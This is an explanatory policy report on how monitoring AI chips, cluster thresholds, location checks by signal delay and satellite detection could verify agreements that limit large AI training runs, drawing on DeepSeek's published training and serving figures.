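# What Monitoring AI Chips and Clusters Can Reveal About Training Runs

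## How AI chips are clustered, and what a verifier needs to know

Monitoring AI chips is a proposed way to check whether companies and states keep to limits on AI development. Developers train the largest AI models on clusters, which are groups of thousands of specialised processors connected by a fast network so that they can work on a single job. Researchers have drafted several international agreements that would restrict such training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that they rely largely on controlling the hardware. A large cluster is difficult to hide, but the job it is running is much easier to hide because the same machines do many kinds of work.

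Hardware is "dual-use" here if it serves both the training that an agreement restricts and work that the agreement permits. Arms-control writers usually use the term for technology with both civilian and military applications. The permitted work includes inference (running a finished model to answer users' queries), small experiments with new methods, scientific simulation, and rendering images for film and design. NVIDIA, the dominant maker of AI chips, sells its current rack of 72 processors for both training and inference. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) collects estimates from around 2020 that inference made up 60% of Google's energy use for machine learning and 90% of the workload at Amazon's cloud business.

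### Chips, nodes and two tiers of network

An AI chip is a processor that specialises in the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. Examples include NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) for data centres, and Google's tensor processing units. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) distinguishes AI chips from the GPUs in gaming computers, which exchange data with one another more slowly. The difference in raw arithmetic is modest, with about 100 high-end gaming cards matching 33 H100s, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

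Manufacturers mount AI chips in servers, also called nodes, which commonly hold eight chips each. Operators stack nodes in racks and connect the racks into a cluster, and one data centre may house several clusters. In 2023, Amazon announced a cluster of 20,000 H100s. Sastry and colleagues calculate that it would draw more than 25 megawatts, based on 10.2 kilowatts per eight-chip node and not counting cooling, storage and networking.

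Such a cluster has two tiers of network. The fast "scale-up" tier connects a small group of chips so tightly that they behave almost as one machine, and the slower "scale-out" tier connects those groups across the building. NVIDIA enlarged its fast group from 8 chips to 72 between two recent generations, and in its current rack each chip can exchange 3.6 terabytes per second with the others. Between racks, each chip has 1.6 terabits (0.2 terabytes) per second, according to the hardware breakdown *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). NVIDIA's figure for the rack counts traffic in both directions, while makers usually rate network cards for one direction, so the fast tier has roughly nine times the capacity of the slow tier.

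Training software follows this layout. The reference notes *LLM training* describe a typical arrangement on a thousand nodes. The chips inside a node split each layer of the model among themselves, which takes constant communication. A chain of 16 nodes holds successive layers. About sixty copies of this chain each work on different data, and traffic between the copies has to cross the slow tier.

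### One training step

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, over thousands or millions of nearly identical steps. Each step has four parts:

1. In the forward pass, every copy of the model processes its share of a batch of data and predicts the next token at each position. The software sums up the errors in a single number, the loss.
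2. In the backward pass, the chips work back through the layers and calculate the gradient: for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly.
3. In gradient synchronisation, the copies exchange their gradients and average them, since each has seen different data.
4. In the weight update, all copies apply the same small change and are identical again.

Baker and colleagues write the cycle as two equations. The gradient at step *i* is *g*ᵢ = ∇*L*(*f*(*X*ᵢ)), where *X*ᵢ is the batch, *f* is the model with its current weights and *L* is the loss. The new weights are *W*ᵢ₊₁ = *W*ᵢ + *u*(*g*₁, …, *g*ᵢ), where *u* is a simple rule that may use earlier gradients. Common reinforcement learning methods, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, also fit this form.

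The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives this from a single layer, which multiplies a matrix of inputs *A* by a matrix of weights *B*. In the forward pass, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers). The backward pass needs two matrix multiplications of the same size, one to compute the gradient for the weights *B* and one to compute the gradient for the inputs *A*, which the preceding layer needs for its own calculation. This adds 4 FLOP per weight per token, for a total of 6, three times as many as inference on the same token. Training a model with *P* weights on *D* tokens therefore takes about 6*PD* FLOP.

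The formula is approximate because it omits the work of comparing each token with the others in its context, which becomes the largest part of a large model's computation only when the context exceeds roughly 64,000 tokens. It also omits recalculation. Saving every intermediate value from a forward pass over four million tokens could take 84 terabytes of memory, so developers often discard some values and calculate them again. The chips then perform more than 6*PD* operations, and anyone inferring the size of a training run from chip activity has to account for the repeated work.

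### One inference request

When a user sends a query, the server splits it into tokens and runs them all through the model at once. This stage, called prefill, also saves intermediate results in the KV cache. The model then generates its answer one token at a time, in a stage called decode. For each new token, the chips must read the weights and the cache from memory again. How To Scale Your Model puts the cache at 8 gigabytes for a moderately large model with a context of about 8,000 tokens.

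As imec's *What is your GPU* explains, arithmetic speed limits the prefill stage of inference, whereas memory speed limits the decode stage. Operators batch many users' requests so that a single reading of the weights serves them all. Inference involves no backward pass or gradients and leaves the weights unchanged.

Copies of a model that serve different users don't need to average gradients, so inference requires far less communication between distant chips than training does. The difference is smaller within a rack. Many current models contain "experts", sub-networks that each process some of the tokens, and NVIDIA describes intensive traffic among all the chips in a rack as tokens travel to their experts and back. This happens in both training and inference, so heavy traffic within a rack is weak evidence of which one is running.

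### Why proposals watch chips

Training also needs data, algorithms, skilled people, electricity and often water. Baker and colleagues compare these resources by how specialised and how bulky they are. Both properties would make a resource practical to oversee, because a specialised resource can be checked with little intrusion into unrelated activity and a bulky one is hard to conceal.

| Resource | Specialised to large-scale AI? | Physical footprint |
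|---|---|---|
| High-end AI chips | Relatively | Relatively large |
| Training data | Somewhat | Small |
| Algorithms | Relatively | Small |
| Researchers and engineers | Somewhat | Medium |
| Electricity | Somewhat, in some cases | Relatively large |
| Cooling water | No | Varies |

After chips, electricity is the next best target for monitoring, and large data centres often have their own substations. But power has many other uses, and a developer could spread the chips out to make the demand less conspicuous. Algorithms and data are poor targets because anyone who has a copy can easily make another. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. A chip, by contrast, can do only so much work, and while one party is using it, another cannot.

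Chips are also countable, and few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them, and three firms supply the high-bandwidth memory. An inspector can therefore track new chips from a handful of factories.

Advocates of chip monitoring concede that it has limits. Shavit notes that once a model exists, people could copy its weights undetectably and run them on consumer GPUs. Monitoring is therefore useful for overseeing the creation of large models and their use at scale, but much less so for detecting a stolen copy in a small office. Better chips and algorithms also keep reducing the hardware needed for a given capability. Baker and colleagues think that holding back any fixed capability indefinitely is probably not viable. They think verification should oversee the newest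 capabilities while others prepare defences.

### What a verifier may ask

In the literature, the prover is the party that operates the chips and must show its compliance, and the verifier is the party that checks that compliance. The prover may be a company under domestic law or a state under a treaty. Shavit assumes a "covert adversary", a prover that would gain from breaking the rules but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. This makes the verifier's task harder, because a measurement that classifies honest workloads correctly may still fail on one designed to fool it.

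Even the easiest question, where the chips are, has only a partial answer. Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts by Epoch AI, a research group, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The sites Epoch AI had mapped, all of them large, held 15% of the total. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centres, partly because many scattered sites might one day train a model together.

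Once a verifier has found the chips, it can estimate how much they could have computed. Suppose there are 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about the speed of an H100. At half their theoretical speed, a common rate in training, they would complete about 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. By the 6*PD* rule, that is enough to train a model with 500 billion weights on 13 trillion tokens. At the same rate of use, it is also enough for that model to process 39 trillion tokens for users. Laws state thresholds in FLOP, but this total is only an estimate of what the cluster could have done, and a verifier can't tell from it whether the chips trained a model or served users. The actual rate of use can range from below 1% to around 90%, according to Baker and colleagues.

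It is harder to establish whether the chips are being used for training, because that depends on what happens inside the building. How useful the answer is depends on the rule. If an agreement only forbids certain training, Baker and colleagues say it can be enough to establish how much computation went to AI development and how much to other purposes, and then examine the development in detail. They find the distinction between training and inference too coarse for most other rules. Developers increasingly use models to generate training data for other models, so a cluster running inference may be doing it to support training.

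A verifier also needs to know what the chips are training. Shavit points out that a model for social benefit and a model for criminal misuse need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. He compares the problem to uranium enrichment, where the same types of centrifuge can produce reactor fuel or bomb material. A rule might limit a model's total training computation, the contents of its data, its score on a test of dangerous abilities, or some combination. Little of this besides total computation could show up in a power reading, so the verifier needs a protected way to test the model, data and code themselves.

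The hardest thing to establish is that nothing has gone undeclared. The verifier needs nearly complete information about every large site and about most of the time its chips spent working, because any sampling or approximation leaves a margin of error that could hide a small violation.

### Declared and undeclared uses

Baker and colleagues develop these questions into a framework, starting from the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that a state's nuclear declarations are both correct and complete. The framework covers the use of thousands of high-end AI chips over several months. Provers would have to declare both the clusters they own and the work they run on them.

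For declared uses, the verifier has two subgoals. Subgoal 1.A is to confirm that the prover did the work it described, whether training, inference or something other than AI. Subgoal 1.B is to confirm that the work, if described truthfully, obeys the rules, since a prover might openly declare a forbidden run and hope that nobody notices. Non-AI work, such as a weather simulation, is hard to check under 1.A because methods for checking neural networks do not apply to it. Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover could move such jobs to ordinary processors, or that the verifier could classify them from their code or patterns of data movement.

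Ruling out undeclared uses also involves two subgoals. Subgoal 2.A is to show that no large secret job ran on a known cluster, for instance through compute accounting, which checks that declared jobs add up to all the work the chips could have done. Subgoal 2.B is to show that there are no secret clusters. A prover who wanted to cheat would target whichever subgoal is easiest to defeat, so a regime is roughly as strong as its weakest part. Baker and colleagues add that a prover might combine several small violations, each below the limit, so they propose stricter thresholds within each subgoal as a buffer.

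They then identify six layers of verification, each of which could in principle meet all the subgoals by itself:

- security features inside the chips, which log traces of their activity
- network taps, which intercept the data passing between chips
- analog sensors, which record physical quantities such as power use
- whistleblower programmes for employees
- interviews with personnel
- national intelligence work

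Features inside the chips reveal the most about a workload, but the verifier must trust the chips' suppliers, and operators may have to replace insecure older chips. Operators could fit some taps and sensors to existing machines. The three layers that rely on people need the least preparation, and their effectiveness depends on how many employees know of a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until research on them advances substantially.

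## Which clusters the rules single out, and what locating them shows

No agreement could cover every computer, so its drafters have to decide how large a cluster must be before its owner has to declare it. A US executive order of 2023 applied to clusters of roughly 100,000 AI chips, whereas a treaty drafted in 2025 would apply to any cluster of more than 16. Both thresholds are based on how fast a cluster could calculate, which an inspector can work out by identifying and counting the chips.

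### Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from two groups (Federal Register, 2023). Companies that were developing large general-purpose models, or had shown that they intended to, would report on their training plans, the ownership and protection of their model weights, and the results of safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" would report its existence, location and computing power.

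The Secretary was to write technical conditions for both duties. Until then, a cluster counted if it met three tests at once:

- The machines were in a single data centre.
- Links of over 100 gigabits per second connected the machines "transitively", so two machines counted as connected if a chain of fast links led from one to the other.
- The theoretical maximum speed of the whole cluster was 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI, on either integers or decimal numbers.

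A model counted if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³.

An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At that speed, reaching the order's threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second would take about 101,000 H100s, five times the size of the cluster that Amazon announced in 2023. At 10.2 kilowatts per eight-chip server, the servers alone would draw about 129 megawatts. But the order did not specify a number format, and an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. If "theoretical maximum" is taken literally, about 51,000 chips would have been enough to reach the threshold.

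Training software rarely gets the full theoretical speed out of the hardware. At 40% utilisation, a cluster exactly on the line would complete a reportable training run in

*T* = 10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10²⁰) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

A cluster 1% below the line would have needed only about seven hours longer, but its owner would not have had to report it. The developer still had to report the run, so the order did not rely on the cluster test alone. The cluster test did matter for regulations that Commerce was to propose, under which American cloud providers would report foreign customers who trained large models. The interim definition covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and the customer trained it on a cluster that met all three tests, so a customer could have avoided the rule by splitting the run between smaller clusters.

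### The draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a far lower threshold in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and argue that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the development of such AI.

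The treaty would prohibit concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, fill two ordinary servers and have a combined peak speed of 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. The executive order's cluster is about 6,300 times larger.

The treaty would also limit training directly, by banning runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of proposals also lists a separate ban at 10²³ FLOP for post-training (further training of an existing model). Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They note that several existing models are just above the 10²⁴ limit, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴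 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴.

At 40% utilisation, two servers with 16 H100s between them would take five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. The cluster rule therefore gives a wide margin of protection against the large runs that the treaty bans outright, but less against smaller violations. The same chips would reach the 10²³ limit on post-training in six months and the 10²² threshold for approval in 18 days, without entering a monitored facility. Inspectors would have to learn of such runs in some other way, such as from an employee.

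### Why clusters for serving and science count too

Both tests measure what a cluster could do. The executive order's phrase "for training AI" described the type of speed to count, and anyone who possessed a cluster above the threshold had to report it. A company that used 101,000 H100s only to answer chatbot queries, or a laboratory that used them for climate simulations, would have had the same duty as a company that trained models on them.

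Scher and colleagues designed their treaty with this in mind. They want people to keep using existing AI systems, so many monitored facilities would be running permitted inference. Inspectors would first check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones, and initially they would need continuous physical access to the hardware. Scher and colleagues hope tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips would later reduce the number of inspections. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents determines which facilities the inspectors enter.

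Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals that would prohibit clusters faster than 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP per second, equal to about 10,000 and 101,000 H100s respectively. Each would also require a licence starting at a hundredth of its prohibited speed. An inspector could check a limit on a cluster's speed by counting chips, without knowing what they were running. But such a limit would apply equally to online services and scientific work that nobody wanted to restrict.

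### Reporting rules in late 2026

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which ended its requirement to report clusters. The main AI reporting laws that have taken effect since then apply to models. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP to report serious safety incidents. Neither law requires the owner of a large cluster to report it.

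US policy still defines large AI facilities, but now to speed up their construction. The White House's July 2025 order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, covers projects that add more than 100 megawatts of load for "AI inference, training, simulation, or synthetic data generation". A data centre for 101,000 H100s would qualify whichever of these four uses it was built for.

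The US government's current efforts to locate AI chips are mostly part of export control. It has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since 2022, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), the department argued that buyers could otherwise avoid the restrictions by renting computing power from data centres in third countries. Soon afterwards, NVIDIA announced that certain cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of NVIDIA products so that the Commerce Department can audit them.

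### How signal delay shows a chip's location

Export officials lose sight of many chips after the first sale. A chip may pass from its designer to a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the user, and it can be diverted at each sale. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The figure is very uncertain because researchers have to extrapolate from the schemes investigators discovered. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes one deal, first reported by Bloomberg, in which more than 8,000 AI chips reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. If those chips were as fast as H100s, they could reach the draft treaty's 10²⁴ limit in under four days.

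One way to check on a chip after export is to measure how quickly it answers a message. A typical check has four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from the holder of that chip's key.
4. The server converts the time between sending and receiving into a maximum distance.

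No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes time *t*, the chip is at most *d* = *ct*/2 from the server, where *c* is about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres, so if the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in mainland China. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and rarely take a straight path, so the true distance is usually much shorter than the limit.

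Because no signal can travel faster than light, an owner can delay a chip's reply to make the chip seem further away than it is, but can't make it seem closer. This is the main advantage over satellite positioning, where a false radio signal can fool the receiver. Brass and Aarne (2024), in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, conclude that delay is difficult to fake and is precise enough for enforcing export controls, though much less precise than GPS. They think chip makers could implement it in software soon and fairly cheaply.

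The weak point is the secret key, because Scher and Thiergart warn that an owner who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. A computer at the approved site could use the key to answer for a chip in another country, and the delay measured by the server would match the approved site. They expect chips to need better protection against tampering before states could rely on remote checks.

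Low precision also limits how much the method can help in applying a cluster rule. If 100,000 chips all respond to a server within 10 milliseconds, they could be in one hall or in fifty buildings across several countries. The executive order's test required a single data centre and fast links between the machines, and the delay to a distant server establishes neither. An inspector would still need an address and would probably have to visit.

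Tavenner's article is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise, who published a report on location checks in October 2026 with two colleagues at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They compared five kinds of check: physical inspections, mail inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation included GPS, signal delay, and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to. They judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal delay met all four criteria, and all the others fell short on security.

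The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay. But Feldgoise says signal delay has serious limitations and recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results. The researchers expect location checks to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but they don't think anyone can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

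### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require location checks for exported AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group of eight representatives introduced a House version, as Reuters reported in *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Senate bill covered the high-performance chips in two export-control categories. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

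The bill gives the Commerce Department a choice of methods. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which allows software, firmware, hardware or physical security mechanisms. Periodic audits at the buyer's site would be enough, without any signal from the chip. Commerce would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman, who writes as a layperson, objects that the audits could be announced in advance, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the auditors came. The objection seems sound for any regime that relied on audits alone.

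Chip makers have opposed the bill mainly on technical grounds. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, described its tracking requirements in March 2026 as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade associations also want developers to validate the technology at global scale before any law requires it. CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, calls this demand circular because the associations are resisting the deployment that would provide the test. It adds that prototypes already run on H100s and that NVIDIA has described software-based checks as "technically feasible to develop".

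NVIDIA's private view seems to have been closer to that of the bill's supporters. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said the company's representatives told him in technical discussions that they could implement the measures. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Two weeks after that story, NVIDIA announced that it would require location checks from foreign cloud companies, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible.

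It is less clear that tracking would work against a hostile owner. Reuters reported in 2025 that Google already tracks the AI chips in its own data centres, but Google has no reason to evade its own tracking. A smuggler would have a strong motive to steal keys, disconnect chips or tamper with the software.

As of 9 December 2026, the bill is close to passing but not yet law. Congressional leaders decided to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, as *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Negotiators released the combined text on 8 December. The House Rules Committee was due to consider it the next day, before final votes in both chambers, according to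 Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

Even a perfect location check would not show what a chip is being used for. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in a server in Singapore, which might be running cloud services for an American company or might belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The article treats this as a reason to reject tracking. The objection is correct if the aim is to enforce a limit on training, but it goes too far if the aim is to find smuggled chips, since a chip in a forbidden country is a violation whatever it is doing.

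### Finding sites that nobody has declared

Location checks work only on chips that respond. Many existing chips lack suitable software, and an owner who wanted to hide a cluster would keep it offline. Verifiers would have to find such sites from outside.

Using public information, Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million chips to a particular company. It attributes 1.12 million of these to China in general and the other 3.36 million to a mixture of small companies and unknown owners. It placed 15% of all chips at known sites, but a determined search could locate more, because Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That limit is high, because a million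 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three days.

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and typically needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, and few ordinary buildings of that size have such equipment. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

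Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can practically detect data centres down to about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. Their main evidence is a program by Joshua Clymer that identifies data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but none of the smaller ones, of which there were only four. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may well be able to detect smaller sites.

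Electricity records have a similar limit, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily day and night, as data centres do. The United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. Worldwide, between 335 and 1,325 data centres use more than 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts, the demand of about 100 H100s. An owner who generated electricity on site would not appear in a utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if its owner actively hides the site.

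The table shows how long clusters of various sizes would take to reach the limits in the two rules, assuming 40% utilisation and 989 trillion FLOP per second per chip.

| H100s | What the number corresponds to | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Draft treaty's cluster limit | 5 years | 500 years |
| 100 | One 12-metre container | 10 months | 80 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling like a hospital's | 29 days | 8 years |
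| 10,000 | Approximate limit for satellites | 3 days | 10 months |
| 101,000 | Executive order's cluster test | 7 hours | 29 days |

Satellites are thus well suited to a rule like the executive order's. A cluster a tenth of the size the order covers would still be about large enough to see, and would take most of a year to complete a reportable run. Satellites are of little help with the draft treaty, because a container of 100 H100s could exceed its limit within ten months. Scher and colleagues would supplement satellites with sales records, mandatory reports, intelligence work, power monitoring, surprise inspections and whistleblowers to find existing chips, and would track new ones from the factory.

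Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the threshold at which a policy stops being effective. They apply it to three tasks: keeping monitored sites within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as thresholds fall. Inspectors can monitor known chips one by one, and a few manufacturers supply all the new ones, so a lower threshold makes the first two tasks more expensive but not impossible. But small hidden sites look like ordinary buildings. If new chips were tracked perfectly, inspectors would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began.

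Thresholds will probably have to fall as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a threshold that started at clusters of 101,000 H100s would have to fall to the satellite limit in about two years to keep covering the same abilities. This is one reason their treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms.

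### An upper bound on training

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can calculate the most training that could have happened there. If a site has *N* chips, each with a peak speed of *F*, and they have been there for time *t*, the total computation *C* satisfies *C* ≤ *N* × *F* × *t*. This limit holds for any workload, provided *F* is the peak speed for the number format in use.

Sixteen H100s running at full 16-bit speed for 90 days could perform at most 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about an eighth of the draft treaty's limit on a training run. An inspector could use this bound to rule out a full run of the banned size on those machines without examining any code. Scher and Thiergart propose excluding incapable sites this way so that inspectors can concentrate on examining the rest more closely. They caution that several sites of around 5,000 chips might work together on one run, so an inspector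 would have to add up their capacity in that case.

For large clusters, the bound is too loose to show whether they trained a reportable model. Over the same 90 days, the executive order's cluster could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation, three times the order's reporting threshold for a model. It could have done any amount of training from zero to that total, and confirming its address would not narrow the range.

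## DeepSeek's machines: training and serving models on the same cluster

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published unusually detailed figures on both training and serving its models. It did both on NVIDIA's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between the chips in a server. At the busiest point of one day in February 2025, DeepSeek was using 2,224 of these chips to answer users' queries, compared with the 2,048 it had used to train the underlying model.

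### Pretraining DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 is a language model with 671 billion weights. Most of them belong to experts, which each process only some tokens, so the model uses 37 billion weights for any one token. According to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the training cluster had 256 servers with eight H800s each. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on the whole cluster. Later stages brought the total to 2.788 million chip-hours, which excludes research and experiments before the final run.

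Pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6*PD* rule, counting only the 37 billion weights in use. That is more than three times the limit in the treaty Scher and colleagues drafted, but a thirtieth of the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110. The cluster was 128 times the size the treaty would allow outside monitored facilities and about 2% of the size the executive order covered.

### A day of serving

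DeepSeek's *Day 6*, published in March 2025 as the last in a week of technical releases, describes the company's serving system and gives figures for the 24 hours from noon on 27 February, Beijing time. The service ran two models, V3 and the reasoning model R1, which share an architecture. It used 278 servers at its peak and 226.75 on average, or about 1,814 chips. Users sent 608 billion tokens, more than half of which the system had already processed and stored, and received 168 billion in return. At 2 FLOP per active weight for each token newly processed or generated, this comes to about 3.2 × 10²² FLOP, roughly half of what the training cluster did in an average day of pretraining.

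Demand was high during the day and low at night, so DeepSeek used all its nodes for serving during peak hours and moved some of them to research and training at night.

The documents do not establish that the servers that trained V3 later served it. The technical report refers to "the H800 cluster" in both contexts, and *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts just over two thousand chips on the training network, which is consistent with the same servers doing both jobs. But SemiAnalysis believes DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and as many H100s, partly in different places, which it shared with the investment fund High-Flyer. If that is right, "all nodes" meant all the nodes in a serving pool. Either way, DeepSeek moved identical servers between training and serving every day.

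The difference between peak and average use was about 51 servers, or 9,840 chip-hours over the day. DeepSeek has not published how much of this time went to training. If all of it did, and the chips ran as efficiently as in V3's pretraining, they would have completed about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP a day. One night of training would exceed the level at which the draft treaty requires approval for a training run. At that rate, training in the spare hours would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level the treaty bans outright, in 82 days, and would match the compute used to pretrain V3 in nine months.

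### Why serving needs a fast network

V3 is too large to fit on one server, let alone one chip. At one byte per weight, it takes up 671 gigabytes. Each H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), so a server with eight of them has 640.

Serving also needs memory for the KV cache. V3's is unusually compact, at 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Even so, a conversation with about 5,000 tokens of context, the average in DeepSeek's service, takes up 350 megabytes.

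The experts create most of the traffic between chips. Nearly every layer of V3 has 256 experts, eight of which process any given token, plus one that processes every token. DeepSeek spreads the experts over many chips so that each chip reads only a few experts' weights from memory, and it pools many users' requests so that each expert has enough tokens to process. Because the experts are on different chips, a token's intermediate values travel to other chips and back in almost every layer.

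Zhao and colleagues calculate how far the network limits the speed of an answer. They assume that each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. A token consists of about 7,000 numbers, which go out to nine experts at one byte each and come back at two bytes each. Over a link of 50 gigabytes per second, the transfer for one layer takes

(1 + 2) × 32 × 9 × 7,000 ÷ (50 × 10⁹) seconds = 121 microseconds.

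DeepSeek splits the requests into two halves, so that one half computes while the other communicates. Each layer therefore takes at least twice as long as one transfer, and all 61 layers take at least 14.8 milliseconds. A user could receive at most 67 tokens per second, even if computation took no longer than communication. In a newer NVIDIA rack, where 72 chips exchange data at 900 gigabytes per second, the theoretical limit would be about 1,200 tokens per second. DeepSeek's users received 20 to 22.

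DeepSeek also needs fast links between the servers that read a prompt and those that write the answer. These two stages strain the hardware differently, so DeepSeek runs them on separate groups of servers. The first group must then send the KV cache to the second. At 50 gigabytes per second, a 350-megabyte cache takes 7 milliseconds to transfer. Over a one-gigabit office connection, it would take almost three seconds.

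*Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated 192 arrangements for serving DeepSeek V4 Flash, a smaller and more recent model. On average, communication accounted for 96% of the total time, and the slowest arrangement took 21 times as long as the fastest. The average includes some badly chosen arrangements, and a well-tuned service can avoid much of the delay by computing while data is being transferred. Even so, an operator who serves such models has a commercial reason to buy the kind of network an inspector might associate with training.

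### Serving groups and the training cluster

The table compares the groups that DeepSeek used for each job. The last column gives the number of chips that shared the experts of a single layer.

| Job | Servers | Chips | Chips sharing a layer's experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining V3 | 256 | 2,048 | 64 |
| Reading prompts | 4 | 32 | 32 |
| Writing answers, December 2024 design | 40 | 320 | 320 |
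| Writing answers, February 2025 | 18 | 144 | 144 |

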